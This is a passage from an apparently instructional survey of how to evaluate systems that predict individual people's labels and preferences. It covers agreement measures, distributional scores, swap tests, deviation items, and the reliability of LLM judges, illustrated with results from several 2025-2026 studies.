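F1 measures how well a system finds the items to which a person gives one particular label. It combines precision (the share of the system's flags that the person agrees with) and recall (the share of the person's offensive comments that the system flags):

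F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second filter's precision and recall are both 1/5, so its F1 is 0.2, while the filter that never flags anything scores 0. Researchers often calculate F1 for each label and take the mean, which they call macro F1. If a person finds nothing offensive, F1 for the "offensive" label alone is zero or undefined however well the filter does. Single-label F1 also suits preference pairs poorly, because "A" is just the name of one response.

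Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement we would expect if the person and the system each used every label as often as they do now, but chose labels independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. The second filter and the person would agree on 90.5% of comments by chance (0.05² + 0.95²), so 92% accuracy gives a kappa of only 0.16.

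In the five-person table, the majority rule chooses A on half the pairs, so chance agreement is 50% for everyone. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8 for persons 1 to 4 and (0.3 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.4 for person 5, with a mean of 0.56. The negative value means that reversing every prediction would raise accuracy for person 5, in this case from 30% to 70%.

According to *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, kappa becomes unstable when some labels are much more common than others, so it's best to report it alongside plain accuracy. Kappa also doesn't discount agreement that comes from predicting popular taste. The majority rule scores 0.8 for persons 1 to 4 without using any information about them as individuals, and only a comparison with simple predictors can reveal this problem.

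For ratings, the evaluator needs to know how far off each prediction was. There are two common measures, both divided by the range of the scale so that scores from different scales are comparable:

normalized absolute error = average of |rating − prediction| / range

normalized squared error = average of (rating − prediction)² / range²

If a system predicts that Ana will rate a response 65 out of 100 and she rates it 45, the absolute error is 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale and the squared error is 0.04. The two measures can rank systems differently. Suppose one system misses by 10 points on each of four responses, and another is exactly right on three and misses the fourth by 40. Both have a mean absolute error of 0.1, but their mean squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04. Squared error is the better choice if one large miss would bother the user more than several small ones.

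Some papers report the correlation between ratings and predictions instead. As James points out, two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even if one is always higher. The difference doesn't matter if the system only has to pick the better of two responses, but a filter that hides everything above a person's limit would hide the wrong things.

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, compared 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets. They used normalized squared error because it works across scales and reflects the size of each miss. The methods did worse for people who disagreed more with others. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with a 0.025 increase in normalized squared error, which on a 100-point scale would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25. The number of labels a person had contributed made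 no significant difference.

The study can't separate unusual tastes from careless labelling, since either would make these people disagree more with others. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want high performance should focus on guidelines that increase agreement. For preference data, this could raise scores without making the systems better at giving people what they want.

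### Agreement among raters

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much raters agree with each other. It works with any number of raters, allows for missing labels and can treat a small difference in ratings as a smaller disagreement than a large one:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For labels without an order, D_o is how often two people who judged the same item disagree, and D_e is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset differ. In the five-person table, pairs of people disagree 42% of the time. The table contains 24 As and 26 Bs, so two random labels differ 50.9% of the time (2 × 24 × 26 / (50 × 49)). Alpha is 1 − 0.42 / 0.509 = 0.18, which most researchers would call poor.

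We can't judge a system by a low alpha, because the formula doesn't use the system's predictions. Alpha is 0.18 whether we test the majority rule, which matches 78% of the labels, or the system that gives person 5 their own answers, which matches 92%.

Alpha also does not set a limit on how well a system can do. Each of the five people would make the same choices again, so a perfect system could match all 50 labels. Suppose instead that all five had the same tastes and each departed from their usual choice 30% of the time. Pairs of them would also disagree on 42% of comparisons (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), but no system could match more than 70% of their labels on average. Alpha would be about the same in both cases. Xu and Jurgens make this criticism of agreement measures in general, saying that they conflate ambiguity with unreliability.

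Trying to raise alpha can also damage a dataset. Removing person 5 from the table raises alpha from 0.18 to 0.61, but it also removes the only person whom the majority rule fails. Alpha is more useful when raters are supposed to be applying a written rule, since a low value is then a good reason to look at the guidelines.

### Measures for a population

A distributional score compares the shares of people that a system predicts will give each label with the shares that did. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences:

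Manhattan distance = Σ |predicted share − actual share|

If 80% of people choose A and the system predicts 60%, the distance is |0.6 − 0.8| + |0.4 − 0.2| = 0.4. The distance can range from 0 to 2. Half of it is the share of predicted labels that would have to change to match the distribution of people's choices, here 20%.

Squaring the differences before adding them gives what *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) calls the soft Brier score, which is 0.08 in this example. As with ratings, squaring penalizes large misses more. For example, one system might be 20 points off on each of two items, while another is 40 points off on the first and exact on the second. Both have the same average Manhattan distance, but the second system's average soft Brier score is twice as high.

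The Manhattan distance ignores the order of labels, which is a problem for rating scales. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the smallest total distance that the predicted shares would have to move along the scale to match the actual ones. On a scale with steps of one:

Wasserstein distance = Σ |predicted share at or below k − actual share at or below k|, added over each point k

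In one dataset of conversations, someone walks into a room, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four people rated how sarcastic this was on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave 1, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose one system predicts that all four would answer 4 and another that all four would answer 6. Both predictions are at the maximum Manhattan distance of 2 from the actual ratings, because nobody gave either answer. The Wasserstein distances are 2.25 and 4.25, so they correctly place the first system closer.

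The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both sets of shares with their average. If p and q are the two sets and m is halfway between them:

JS divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the Jensen-Shannon distance, as *A Guide to Similarity Measures* (2024) explains. For the item with an actual share of 80% and a prediction of 60%, the divergence is 0.035 and the distance is 0.19. The two are easy to confuse, so readers comparing scores across papers need to know which one each paper reports. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, chose the distance because it is symmetric and always between 0 and 1.

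Many older papers use cross-entropy, which is −Σ actual share × log(predicted share). If 80% of people choose A, predictions of 60% and 100% are both off by 20 points, but the second gets an infinite penalty because it gives a share of zero to a label that some people chose. A perfect prediction also scores above zero unless everyone agrees.

Distributional scores also need many raters per item. Suppose 80% of a population would choose A and the system predicts exactly that. If we test it against five randomly chosen people, the average Manhattan distance between their shares and the prediction will be 0.26 by chance alone. With 100 people, it falls to about 0.06. Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 labels for each item, but many datasets have only about five.

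### The right shares for the wrong people

A system can get every share right and still predict individuals badly. In nine of the ten pairs in the five-person table, four people agree and one dissents. If a system predicts one dissent on each of these pairs but always assigns it to the wrong person, it is wrong about two people, the real dissenter and the supposed one, and right about three. On pair 1, two people dissent. If the system assigns both dissents to the wrong people, it is right about only one person. In total, it matches 9 × 3 + 1 = 28 of 50 labels.

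| System | Average Manhattan distance | Individual labels matched |
|---|---|---|
| Right shares, dissents assigned to the wrong people | 0 | 56% |
| Person 5's own answers, majority label for the others | 0.16 | 92% |
| Majority label for everyone | 0.44 | 78% |

The system with a perfect distributional score is the worst of the three at predicting individuals. A distributional score doesn't depend on who gives which label, so it can't replace individual scores. However, a system that predicts every person's label correctly also correctly predicts the share of those people who give each label.

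Research on label variation still often reports only distributional scores. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing All Sides*, prompted language models to consider several perspectives when judging hate speech, sexism and irony. They mainly measured Jensen-Shannon divergence, and also reported cross-entropy and F1. In one condition the models predicted each rater's label, but the researchers converted these predictions to shares of each label before scoring them. The prompts brought the models' predicted shares closer to people's, but the scores don't show whether the models predicted any particular rater better.

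### Averaging over labels or over people

Suppose one rater has given 900 labels, and the system predicts 90% of them correctly. Ten other raters have given 10 labels each, and the system predicts 50% of each rater's labels correctly. If we pool the labels, the system predicts 860 of 1,000 correctly, or 86%. If we instead average the accuracies of the 11 raters, we get (90% + 10 × 50%) / 11 = 53.6%.

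The pooled score describes a randomly chosen label, and the average over people describes a randomly chosen person. A company might reasonably use the pooled score to estimate how many requests its system handles well, if the number of labels reflects how much each person uses it. The evaluator should average over people to find out how many people the system suits. But that average, 53.6% here, doesn't match anyone's score either, so the evaluator should also make the individual scores available.

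The two averages can rank systems differently on real data. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, tested a method in which a small network generates adjustments to a language model for each rater. They compared it with a model trained on majority labels, which gives everyone the same answer. These are the macro F1 scores on EPIC, a dataset in which 74 people judged whether replies on social media were ironic:

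| Model | All labels pooled | Averaged over people |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Adjusted for each rater | 65.1 | 53.2 |

The adjusted model is about 5 points better when we pool the labels and about 5 points worse when we average over people. Pooling generally gives more weight to raters who contributed more labels, as Ignatev and colleagues say, but that probably isn't the main reason for this difference, because each person in EPIC labelled about 200 items.

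The model more likely learned how often each person says "ironic" without learning which replies they find ironic. Suppose one person calls 90% of replies ironic and another 10%. A system that always predicts "ironic" for the first and "not ironic" for the second has a pooled macro F1 of 0.9. But it never predicts either person's rarer label, so the macro F1 for each person is only 0.47. The evaluator should therefore calculate F1 separately for each person, even when everyone has given the same number of labels.

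Ignatev and colleagues also measured how well predicted disagreement on each item correlated with actual disagreement. On EPIC, their model had a higher correlation than an earlier personalized model (0.28 against 0.20) but a lower F1 averaged over people (53.2 against 59.7). Better predictions of which replies divide people evidently didn't help the model predict who would take which side.

### LeWiDi-2025

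The main public competition in this area is LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements). *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. In Task A, systems predicted the share of raters who gave each label. In Task B, they received a rater's identity and predicted that person's label.

The competition used four datasets:

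- Irony: 18,778 exchanges from social media in nine languages, with 506 raters and about five labels per item.
- Sarcasm: 7,036 English exchanges, rated from 1 to 6 by a pool of 872 people.
- Paraphrase: 500 pairs of questions, rated from −5 to 5 by the same four people.
- Inference: the 500 pairs of statements from VariErr, also labelled by four people, who could choose more than one label.

For irony and inference, the organizers used Manhattan distance in Task A and error rate (the share of labels predicted wrongly) in Task B. For the two rating scales, they used Wasserstein distance and normalized absolute error. One baseline guessed at random, and the other always gave the most frequent answer in the training data. Lower scores are better throughout:

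| Dataset | Task A: best | Task A: most frequent | Task B: best | Task B: most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrase | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

On irony, the best system predicted 71.1% of individual labels correctly, compared with 68.4% for a baseline that always gave the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline, although seven teams beat the baseline for predicting the share of raters who chose each label. The organizers suggest that the large number of raters made individuals harder to predict.

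The results for paraphrase and inference look much better, but each dataset has only four raters, all of whom judged every item. The leading systems also used explanations written by the raters. The task becomes far easier if a system can read a rater's explanation of the label it has to predict, so anyone reusing these datasets should check which explanations the system receives. The paraphrase baseline's error of 0.362 was hardly better than random guessing (0.367), probably because it predicted the most frequent rating rather than the median, which is the constant guess that minimizes absolute error.

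Opt-ICL, the overall winner of both tracks, was a language model whose prompt included as many of the rater's earlier labels as would fit. Its developers found that these examples greatly improved results, while demographic information had a negligible effect. Another team's smaller model did improve when given raters' nationality and ethnicity. The top three teams all calculated their Task A shares from their predictions of individual labels.

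Task B requires individual predictions, but its scores are averaged first over the raters of each item and then over items. Someone who labelled few items therefore has little effect on the score, even if a system gets all of that person's labels wrong. The organizers also note that every rater in the test had appeared in the training data, so the competition couldn't show how well systems predict new people.

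### PersEval

Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *PERSEVAL*, built an evaluation framework that deals with both problems. It calculates F1 at four levels:

- Global: pools every pairing of a text and a person.
- Text: calculates F1 for each text and averages over texts.
- Trait: calculates F1 for the people who share a trait, such as an age group, and averages over the groups.
- User: calculates F1 for each person and averages over people.

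The trait level measures how well a system predicts the individual labels of a group's members, but not whether the group as a whole would endorse the system's answers. Xu and Jurgens also point out that gaps between groups only describe a difference in performance, and someone still has to decide what would be fair.

The framework separates the people who supply training labels (annotators) from the people it tests the system on (users), because a real product mostly serves people who had no part in training it. A system can't personalize for a stranger, so Lo and colleagues define several versions of the test. In the "named" version, the system knows traits such as the user's age group or nationality. In the "unnamed" version, it knows only an identifier and needs a few of the user's labels, which it can receive during training or afterwards. The evaluator also decides whether the system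 may train on other people's labels for the test texts.

The researchers tried this on five English datasets. One of their models was RoBERTa, a small language model they trained on the annotators' labels. On the four datasets with two labels, giving RoBERTa information about the user changed its user-level F1 on new test texts only slightly, by between −0.035 and +0.006.

The exception was DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, where adding information about the user raised user-level F1 from 0.31 to as much as 0.42. But when the model could train on other people's labels for the same conversations, it scored 0.45 without any information about the user, and adding that information didn't help. The original low score therefore seems to have come mostly from a lack of information about the conversations.

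They also prompted larger language models without training them. These are the user-level F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B when it knew nothing about the user, when it had to answer as someone with the user's traits, and when it saw five of the user's own labels:

| Dataset | No information | Traits only | Five of the user's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC (irony) | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| BREXIT (hate speech) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
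| MHS (hate speech) | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| MD-Agreement (offensiveness) | 0.52 | No traits recorded | 0.54 |
| DICES (safety) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The user's own labels helped on four of the five datasets, and on three of five with Mixtral, another model. Traits alone gave mixed results. The gains from users' labels may not be personal, because a model that goes from no examples to five also learns how the task works in general. The researchers also counted refusals as wrong answers, so some differences on hate speech may reflect how often the model refused. The user's labels made Llama and Mixtral vary their predictions more from person to person, but this didn't consistently bring the predicted shares closer to the real ones.

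### Choosing a measure

The measure should follow from the standard that the evaluator chose before collecting any labels:

| What the output should match | Measure | How to average |
|---|---|---|
| One answer for everyone | Accuracy against the reference answer, with F1 or kappa if one label is rare | Over items |
| A group's answer | Accuracy against the answer that the group endorses | Over items, separately for each group |
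| The spread of answers in a population | Manhattan or Jensen-Shannon distance, or Wasserstein distance for rating scales | Over items, with many raters for each |
| Each person's own answer | Accuracy or kappa for choices, normalized absolute or squared error for ratings | Within each person first, then over people |

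## Testing whether a system has learned about the person

A system can score well for each person without having learned anything about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model people's answers to over 500 questions and had it predict the same people's answers in 19 new studies. The predictions scored 74.8 on a scale where 100 means no error. But random answers scored 62.9, and the same model scored 73.4 with no information about the people, so their earlier answers added only 1.4 points. Giving the model 14 demographic facts about each person instead produced a score of 74.6.

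The personal data did raise the average correlation between people's answers and the predictions, from 0.08 with none of it to a still weak 0.20 with all of it.

High scores are easy to achieve because most people agree with the majority on most items, and many people favour one label. An evaluator should therefore compare the system with simple predictors that use only the majority's label or the person's most frequent label.

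### A ladder of comparisons

- Chance: random guessing scores 50% with two labels and 33% with three.
- The same model without personal data: the difference shows what the data added.
- The majority label: predict whatever most people chose for the item.
- The person's most frequent label: always predict "neutral" for someone who usually chooses neutral, whatever the item.
- The swap test: give the system another person's history and check whether its score for the original person falls.

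In the earlier table of five people and ten preference pairs, the majority label matches 78% of the individual labels. Each person chose one of the two responses in six of the ten pairs, so always predicting that person's most frequent label scores 60%. A system that scored 75% for these people might therefore have learned nothing about any of them.

The 78% is slightly inflated because each person's own vote helps decide the majority. The majority of the other four people predicts that person's vote 75% of the time. The problem is worse with three raters per item, where any majority label matches at least two of the three and so can't score below 67%.

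Comparing a system's predictions with and without a person's history can make the system look successful even when it does worse than simpler methods. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) recorded 44,226 choices by players of interactive stories, who usually had four options. GPT-5 correctly predicted 30.9% of the choices without a player's history and 34.2% with it. But always predicting the most popular option scored 36.4%, and a simple method from recommender systems, based on patterns in who chose what, scored 37.7%.

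### What a swap test can show

Suppose a system has learned all the answers in the five-person table. It scores 100% when given each person's own history and 58% on average when given someone else's. The majority-label system doesn't use histories, so it scores 78% either way.

A system that had learned only each person's favourite label would also do worse after a swap, falling from 60% to 48%. A drop therefore shows that the system uses the history, but not that it has learned what the person values.

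Histories also differ in topic. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied a system that sorts news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user's profile.

| What the system had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own history | 79.4% |
| A history built from other users' articles, matched on category and content | 78.4% |
| No history, in training or testing | 77.1% |
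| The history of a similar user | 75.8% |
| No history in testing only | 74.5% |
| The history of a random user | 69.2% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered the score by 10.1 points, but the correct history raised it only 2.3 points above that of a model trained without any history, so most of the drop came from the wrong history misleading the system. When the researchers removed the articles' text and left only their category names, the gap between using a user's own history and a random one was still 8.7 points, so the system was responding largely to topic.

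The table also shows why the comparison model should be trained without personal data. Removing the history only at test time overstates its value, at 4.8 points, because the system has learned to rely on it.

A system can even use a history just to identify the user. Romanova and colleagues trained one version that always paired each user with a particular stranger's history, and it scored 78.9%. Its score fell to 76.1% when it was given the users' own histories, so it may have learned to recognize each user by the stranger's articles. Testing on new people prevents this. In that test, using a person's own history scored just 0.65 points higher than using a similar person's, a difference that could easily be chance. *PRIME* (2025) also replaced users' profiles with those of more and less similar people, and found that its system did best with the right profile. This test is harder than a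 random swap, but its results can still reflect topic as well as taste.

If a swap makes no difference, the system may have missed individual preferences that the data contain. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* by using invented users with known tastes. They trained reward models with one part shared by all users and another fitted to each user. On the invented users, a user's own part beat another user's by 40 percentage points. On PRISM and on Community Alignment, another dataset of real people's preferences, the difference was about zero.

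On Community Alignment, the trained model still beat the original reward model by 3 points, but setting each person's individual part to zero barely changed its accuracy, so it had improved by learning the group's shared taste. The planted preferences show that the method can find strong individual differences, though it might miss weaker ones or differences of another kind.

### PersonaJudge

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, made nearly all of these comparisons in one study. They recruited 32 trained raters for two tasks, choosing the more helpful of two AI responses and choosing the more harmless one. Raters could always answer "neutral". Each task had 21 raters, who judged 100 pairs each, for a total of 4,200 judgments across both tasks. For each rater in a task, the researchers drew examples from 40 judgments and tested predictions on the other 60.

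PersonaJudge puts one to eight of these examples in a language model's prompt. The model first predicts whether the rater has a preference and, if so, then predicts which response they prefer. The researchers tried four models, four numbers of examples and four kinds of example, making 64 versions.

| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Same models, no examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
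| Another rater's examples | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| The rater's own examples, average of all versions | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| The rater's own examples, recommended version | 58.1% | 55.8% |
| The rater's most frequent label | 49.9% | 46.8% |

The recommended version beat the same model without examples by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers picked this version after seeing how all 64 did on the test items. After they corrected for 64 comparisons, only three versions had significant gains on harmlessness and none did on helpfulness.

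The gains on harmlessness were also very uneven across raters. In the paper's results for individual raters, personalization improved accuracy for 10 of the 21 and reduced it for 11. Accuracy in predicting one rater's choices rose from 12% to 53%, which accounts for about 70% of the average gain. This person probably chose "neutral" most of the time. Raters chose "neutral" on 44% of harmlessness items overall, but the models without examples almost never predicted it.

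The swap test is stronger evidence of personalization. On the items where He and colleagues could make the comparison, using a rater's own examples scored 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness than using another rater's. Differences in topic are unlikely to explain this gap, because the researchers assigned conversations to raters at random.

He and colleagues interpret this advantage's growth with more examples as a sign of real personalization. On harmlessness, the advantage rose from zero with one example to 4.1 points with eight, but on helpfulness it was already 4.0 points with one example and only 4.2 with eight. It's surprising that one example would reveal so much about a person. A small part of the advantage may come from two raters who rarely chose "neutral", for whom the researchers had the system always predict a preference. The system also scored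 lower on helpfulness with another rater's examples than with none, so roughly half of the 4.4 points may reflect harm from the wrong examples.

Raters' explanations improved accuracy more than anything else the researchers added. After judging, raters watched replays of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud. Adding transcripts of these explanations to the examples raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness, though only the helpfulness gain was statistically significant. Each explanation took about five minutes, while each judgment took under a minute. Recording mouse movements and clicks took no extra time, but adding those records lowered accuracy on both tasks.

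### The favourite-label comparison

On average, PersonaJudge did not significantly beat the rule of always predicting a rater's most frequent label. It was 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness. If an evaluator already has 40 of someone's labels, counting them takes far less computation than running a language model.

PersonaJudge may still have learned more than people's favourite labels. The prompts contained roughly equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples where possible, so they mostly hid how often each rater chose "neutral". A system that also had this information might beat both methods. The comparison also averages over all 64 versions, including those that the mouse records made worse. The recommended version scored 8 to 9 points above the favourite-label rule, but confirming this would require a test on new items.

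The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may learn more from the same examples. Adding more might help too, although accuracy hardly changed between four and eight examples. He and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge the same items twice, so we can't tell how close 58% is to the noise ceiling.

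Studies of other kinds of judgment show that a system can learn about individuals from little data. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026), people saw three faces and chose the odd one out. Given 20 choices from a new person, a model predicted that person's other choices with 65.0% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for a version that treated everyone alike. The individual model also predicted these choices better than the majority vote of about 23 other people. People seemed to differ mainly in how much weight they gave to shared qualities, which is a simple pattern to learn.

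*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) predicted how much freedom people would give an AI shopping agent to buy things without asking. Models fitted to a person's own labels were right about 72% of the time for the median person, with a range of 55% to 93%. The same kind of model fitted to other people's labels scored between 30% and 68%, and the gap was largest for people with unusual views. Some of the gain from using a person's own labels could come from learning that the person is generally cautious or permissive, so this result also needs a favourite-label comparison.

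### Deviation items

It seems more direct to test a system only on deviation items, where a person's label differs from the majority label. A system that always predicts the majority label scores zero on these items by definition. The five-person table has 11 deviation items among its 50 labels, one for each of persons 1 to 4 and seven for person 5.

A system can get these items right while knowing little about the person. Predicting each person's most frequent label gets 8 of the 11 right, and tossing a coin gets half right on average.

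In PersonaJudge, 20.2% of harmlessness labels and 23.3% of helpfulness labels differed from the majority label among the item's three raters. The system correctly predicted 36.7% of these harmlessness labels and 36.0% of these helpfulness labels. He et al. call this accuracy "unattainable from group-level information", but random guessing among three labels would be right 33% of the time.

They also used two measures of whether the system departs from the majority in the right places:

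- Alignment lift is how often the system departs from the majority when the person does, minus how often it departs when the person agrees with the majority. It was 11.7 percentage points on harmlessness and 14.7 on helpfulness.
- Captured direction covers the deviation items on which the system also departs from the majority. It is the share on which the system chooses the person's label rather than the one remaining label. It was 61.7% and 63.2%, where He and colleagues take 50% as chance.

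For harmlessness, these figures imply that the system departed from the majority on 59.5% of deviation items and 47.8% of other items. When it departed on a deviation item, it chose the right label 61.7% of the time, which gives the 36.7% accuracy on those items.

A system with no personal information could also have a positive alignment lift. Suppose three people label each of 100 items, agreeing on 40 and splitting two to one on 60. A judge that knows nothing about them departs from the majority on 20% of the unanimous items, which are easy, and on 50% of the split ones. People depart from the majority only on split items, so the judge departs 50% of the time when a person does. The 240 labels that match the majority are divided equally between unanimous and split items, so the judge departs on 35% of those. Its alignment lift is the difference, 15 points, which is higher than either of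 PersonaJudge's.

Captured direction has a similar weakness. If most raters prefer A, a dissenter may be more likely to choose "neutral" than B, and a system could exploit this without knowing who the dissenter is. An evaluator should therefore calculate both measures when the model has no examples and when it has another rater's examples. He and colleagues report them only for the personalized system.

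### Slips among the deviations

Choosing items because someone's label was unusual also selects that person's mistakes. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had three people rate 1,000 texts for subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then picked the 220 texts on which one rater was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, and added 30 ordinary texts.

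Two of the raters judged these 250 texts again four months later. Their original ratings of these texts had a correlation below 0.25, but their new ratings correlated at 0.68, slightly higher than their original correlation across all 1,000 texts. Each rater's new ratings also correlated more strongly with the other rater's new ratings than with their own old ones. Many of the extreme disagreements evidently did not reflect lasting differences between the raters.

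Slips can outnumber a person's real differences from the majority. Suppose a person's usual choice differs from a reliable majority on 10 of 100 preference pairs, and they depart from their usual choice 20% of the time, the rate estimated earlier from the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. They will record 8 of the 10 real differences and 18 slips on the other 90 pairs, so only 8 of the 26 deviation items will reflect real differences.

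A system that correctly predicts all of this person's usual choices gets only those 8 right, or 31%. Coin tosses would average 50%, and a system that always predicts the opposite of the majority's choice would get 100%. Scoring only deviation items can therefore rank the best possible system last of these three.

The evaluator can correct this by choosing the deviation items from people's first answers and scoring the system against their second answers. In the example, if slips are independent, 14.4 of the 18 slips return to the majority label on average, and 6.4 of the 8 real differences remain:

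| Prediction | Score against first answers | Score against second answers |
|---|---|---|
| The person's usual choices | 31% | 80% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Always contradict the majority | 100% | 38% |
| Majority label | 0% | 62% |

Scoring systems against the second answers ranks the best one first, with a score equal to its noise ceiling. Keeping only the items on which both answers differ from the majority is less effective, because 36% of those would still be slips. The evaluator should mix the repeated items with ordinary ones, as Gailit and colleagues did, so that people don't realize their answers were unusual. With only 26 deviation items, the margin of error on a score of 80% for one person would be about 15 points, so most evaluators will have to combine these scores across people.

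## Using a language model as the judge

At the rates given earlier, 240 judgments from one person take over five hours and cost about $63, so many researchers use an LLM judge instead. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 papers on personalization from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a large conference on language technology. Eighteen used LLM judges, and only ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable. Just two of the 31 had real users try a system and rate the outputs it made for them.

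### Three jobs for a judge

An LLM judge can score how good a response is in general, score how personalized it is, or predict which response a particular person would choose, and each use needs a different check.

| Job | Question for the judge | What to check the answers against |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring quality | Is this a good response? | Ratings from people who can judge the task |
| Scoring personalization | How well does this response fit what we know about the user? | The user's view of whether the adaptation is accurate and welcome |
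| Predicting a choice | Which response would this user choose? | The user's own choices |

Suppose the user who asked about confronting her uncle is a lawyer and lives in his house. One reply begins "As a lawyer, you know how to win an argument" and tells her to confront him at dinner. The other doesn't mention her job or home and suggests talking to him privately. A judge rating quality might rate both as well written, and a judge rating personalization might rate the first higher because it mentions her job. The user might choose the second because she can't risk being thrown out of the house.

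Balepur and colleagues found a gap between an LLM judge's preferences and real users' preferences while building MyScholarQA, a system that writes research reports. Before answering a question, the system proposes actions such as adding a section on metrics. An LLM judge given synthetic users' profiles chose personalized actions over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. But five real users liked about 60% of the personalized actions and about 60% of the generic ones. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but the judge's strong preference clearly didn't show that people would like the personalized actions more.

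### Checking personalization one step at a time

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, June 2026) compares models with people at three stages of personalization: inferring facts about a user, deciding which facts matter for a request, and writing the response. The dataset contains 550 conversations from 50 real users in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The same three paid raters made 5,949 judgments about inferred facts, 11,919 about relevance and 1,101 about responses. The main models were Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, and four from 2026: Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

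In the first stage, Llama 3.3 listed facts about each user. The raters doubted or rejected an additional 22% of these facts when the conversations came from real people rather than synthetic datasets. In over half of the doubtful cases, the model had generalized too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. It also concluded from a fictional cover letter that a user had five years of marketing experience. A judge that receives such a profile will reward a response for fitting an inaccurate description of the user.

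Many of these errors were easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the human ratings to flag unsupported facts, then sent the flagged facts back to the extraction model for revision. In a test on 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

At the second stage, human raters and models decided whether each fact should affect the response to a new prompt. The models agreed with each other more (average kappa 0.597) than the raters agreed with each other (0.426), but the models agreed much less with the raters (0.300). So agreement between model judges doesn't show that their judgments match people's.

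The main cause was that models considered far more facts relevant. Each rater marked about 20% as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. If a person marks 20% and a model marks 50%, kappa can't exceed 0.4 even if the model finds every fact that the person marked:

- observed agreement: 20% both yes + 50% both no = 0.70
- chance agreement: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.50
- kappa: (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

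A small model labeled a user's creativity as relevant to answering a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. After training on the raters' majority labels, the same model labeled it not relevant. Training raised the share of the model's "relevant" labels that matched the raters' majority from 27% to 61%.

In the third stage, each model wrote responses using only the facts that most raters had considered relevant. The raters compared each personalized response with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. They rated 54.6% of the personalized responses equal to or worse than the generic ones, though the average rating was still slightly above 3.

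| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the raters' average |
|---|---|---|
| Three human raters | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

Every model overestimated the benefit of personalization. Llama 3.3's ratings correlated most strongly with people's ratings but were also the most inflated, so an evaluator who checked only the correlation would have missed the inflation.

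The low correlations partly reflect disagreement among the raters, whose ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325. From that figure, we would expect a fourth similar rater to correlate with the average of the three at roughly:

0.325 × √3 / √(1 + 2 × 0.325) = 0.44

The best judge, at about 0.37, was therefore not far behind another outside rater. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 were much worse.

Some judges also rewarded responses for mentioning the user explicitly, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". Human raters were almost indifferent to such phrases, rating responses that contained them only 0.03 points higher than those that didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake from the other judges and rated responses with such phrases 0.39 points lower. Models that used the phrases more often when writing tended to reward them more when judging, although this pattern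 comes from only five models.

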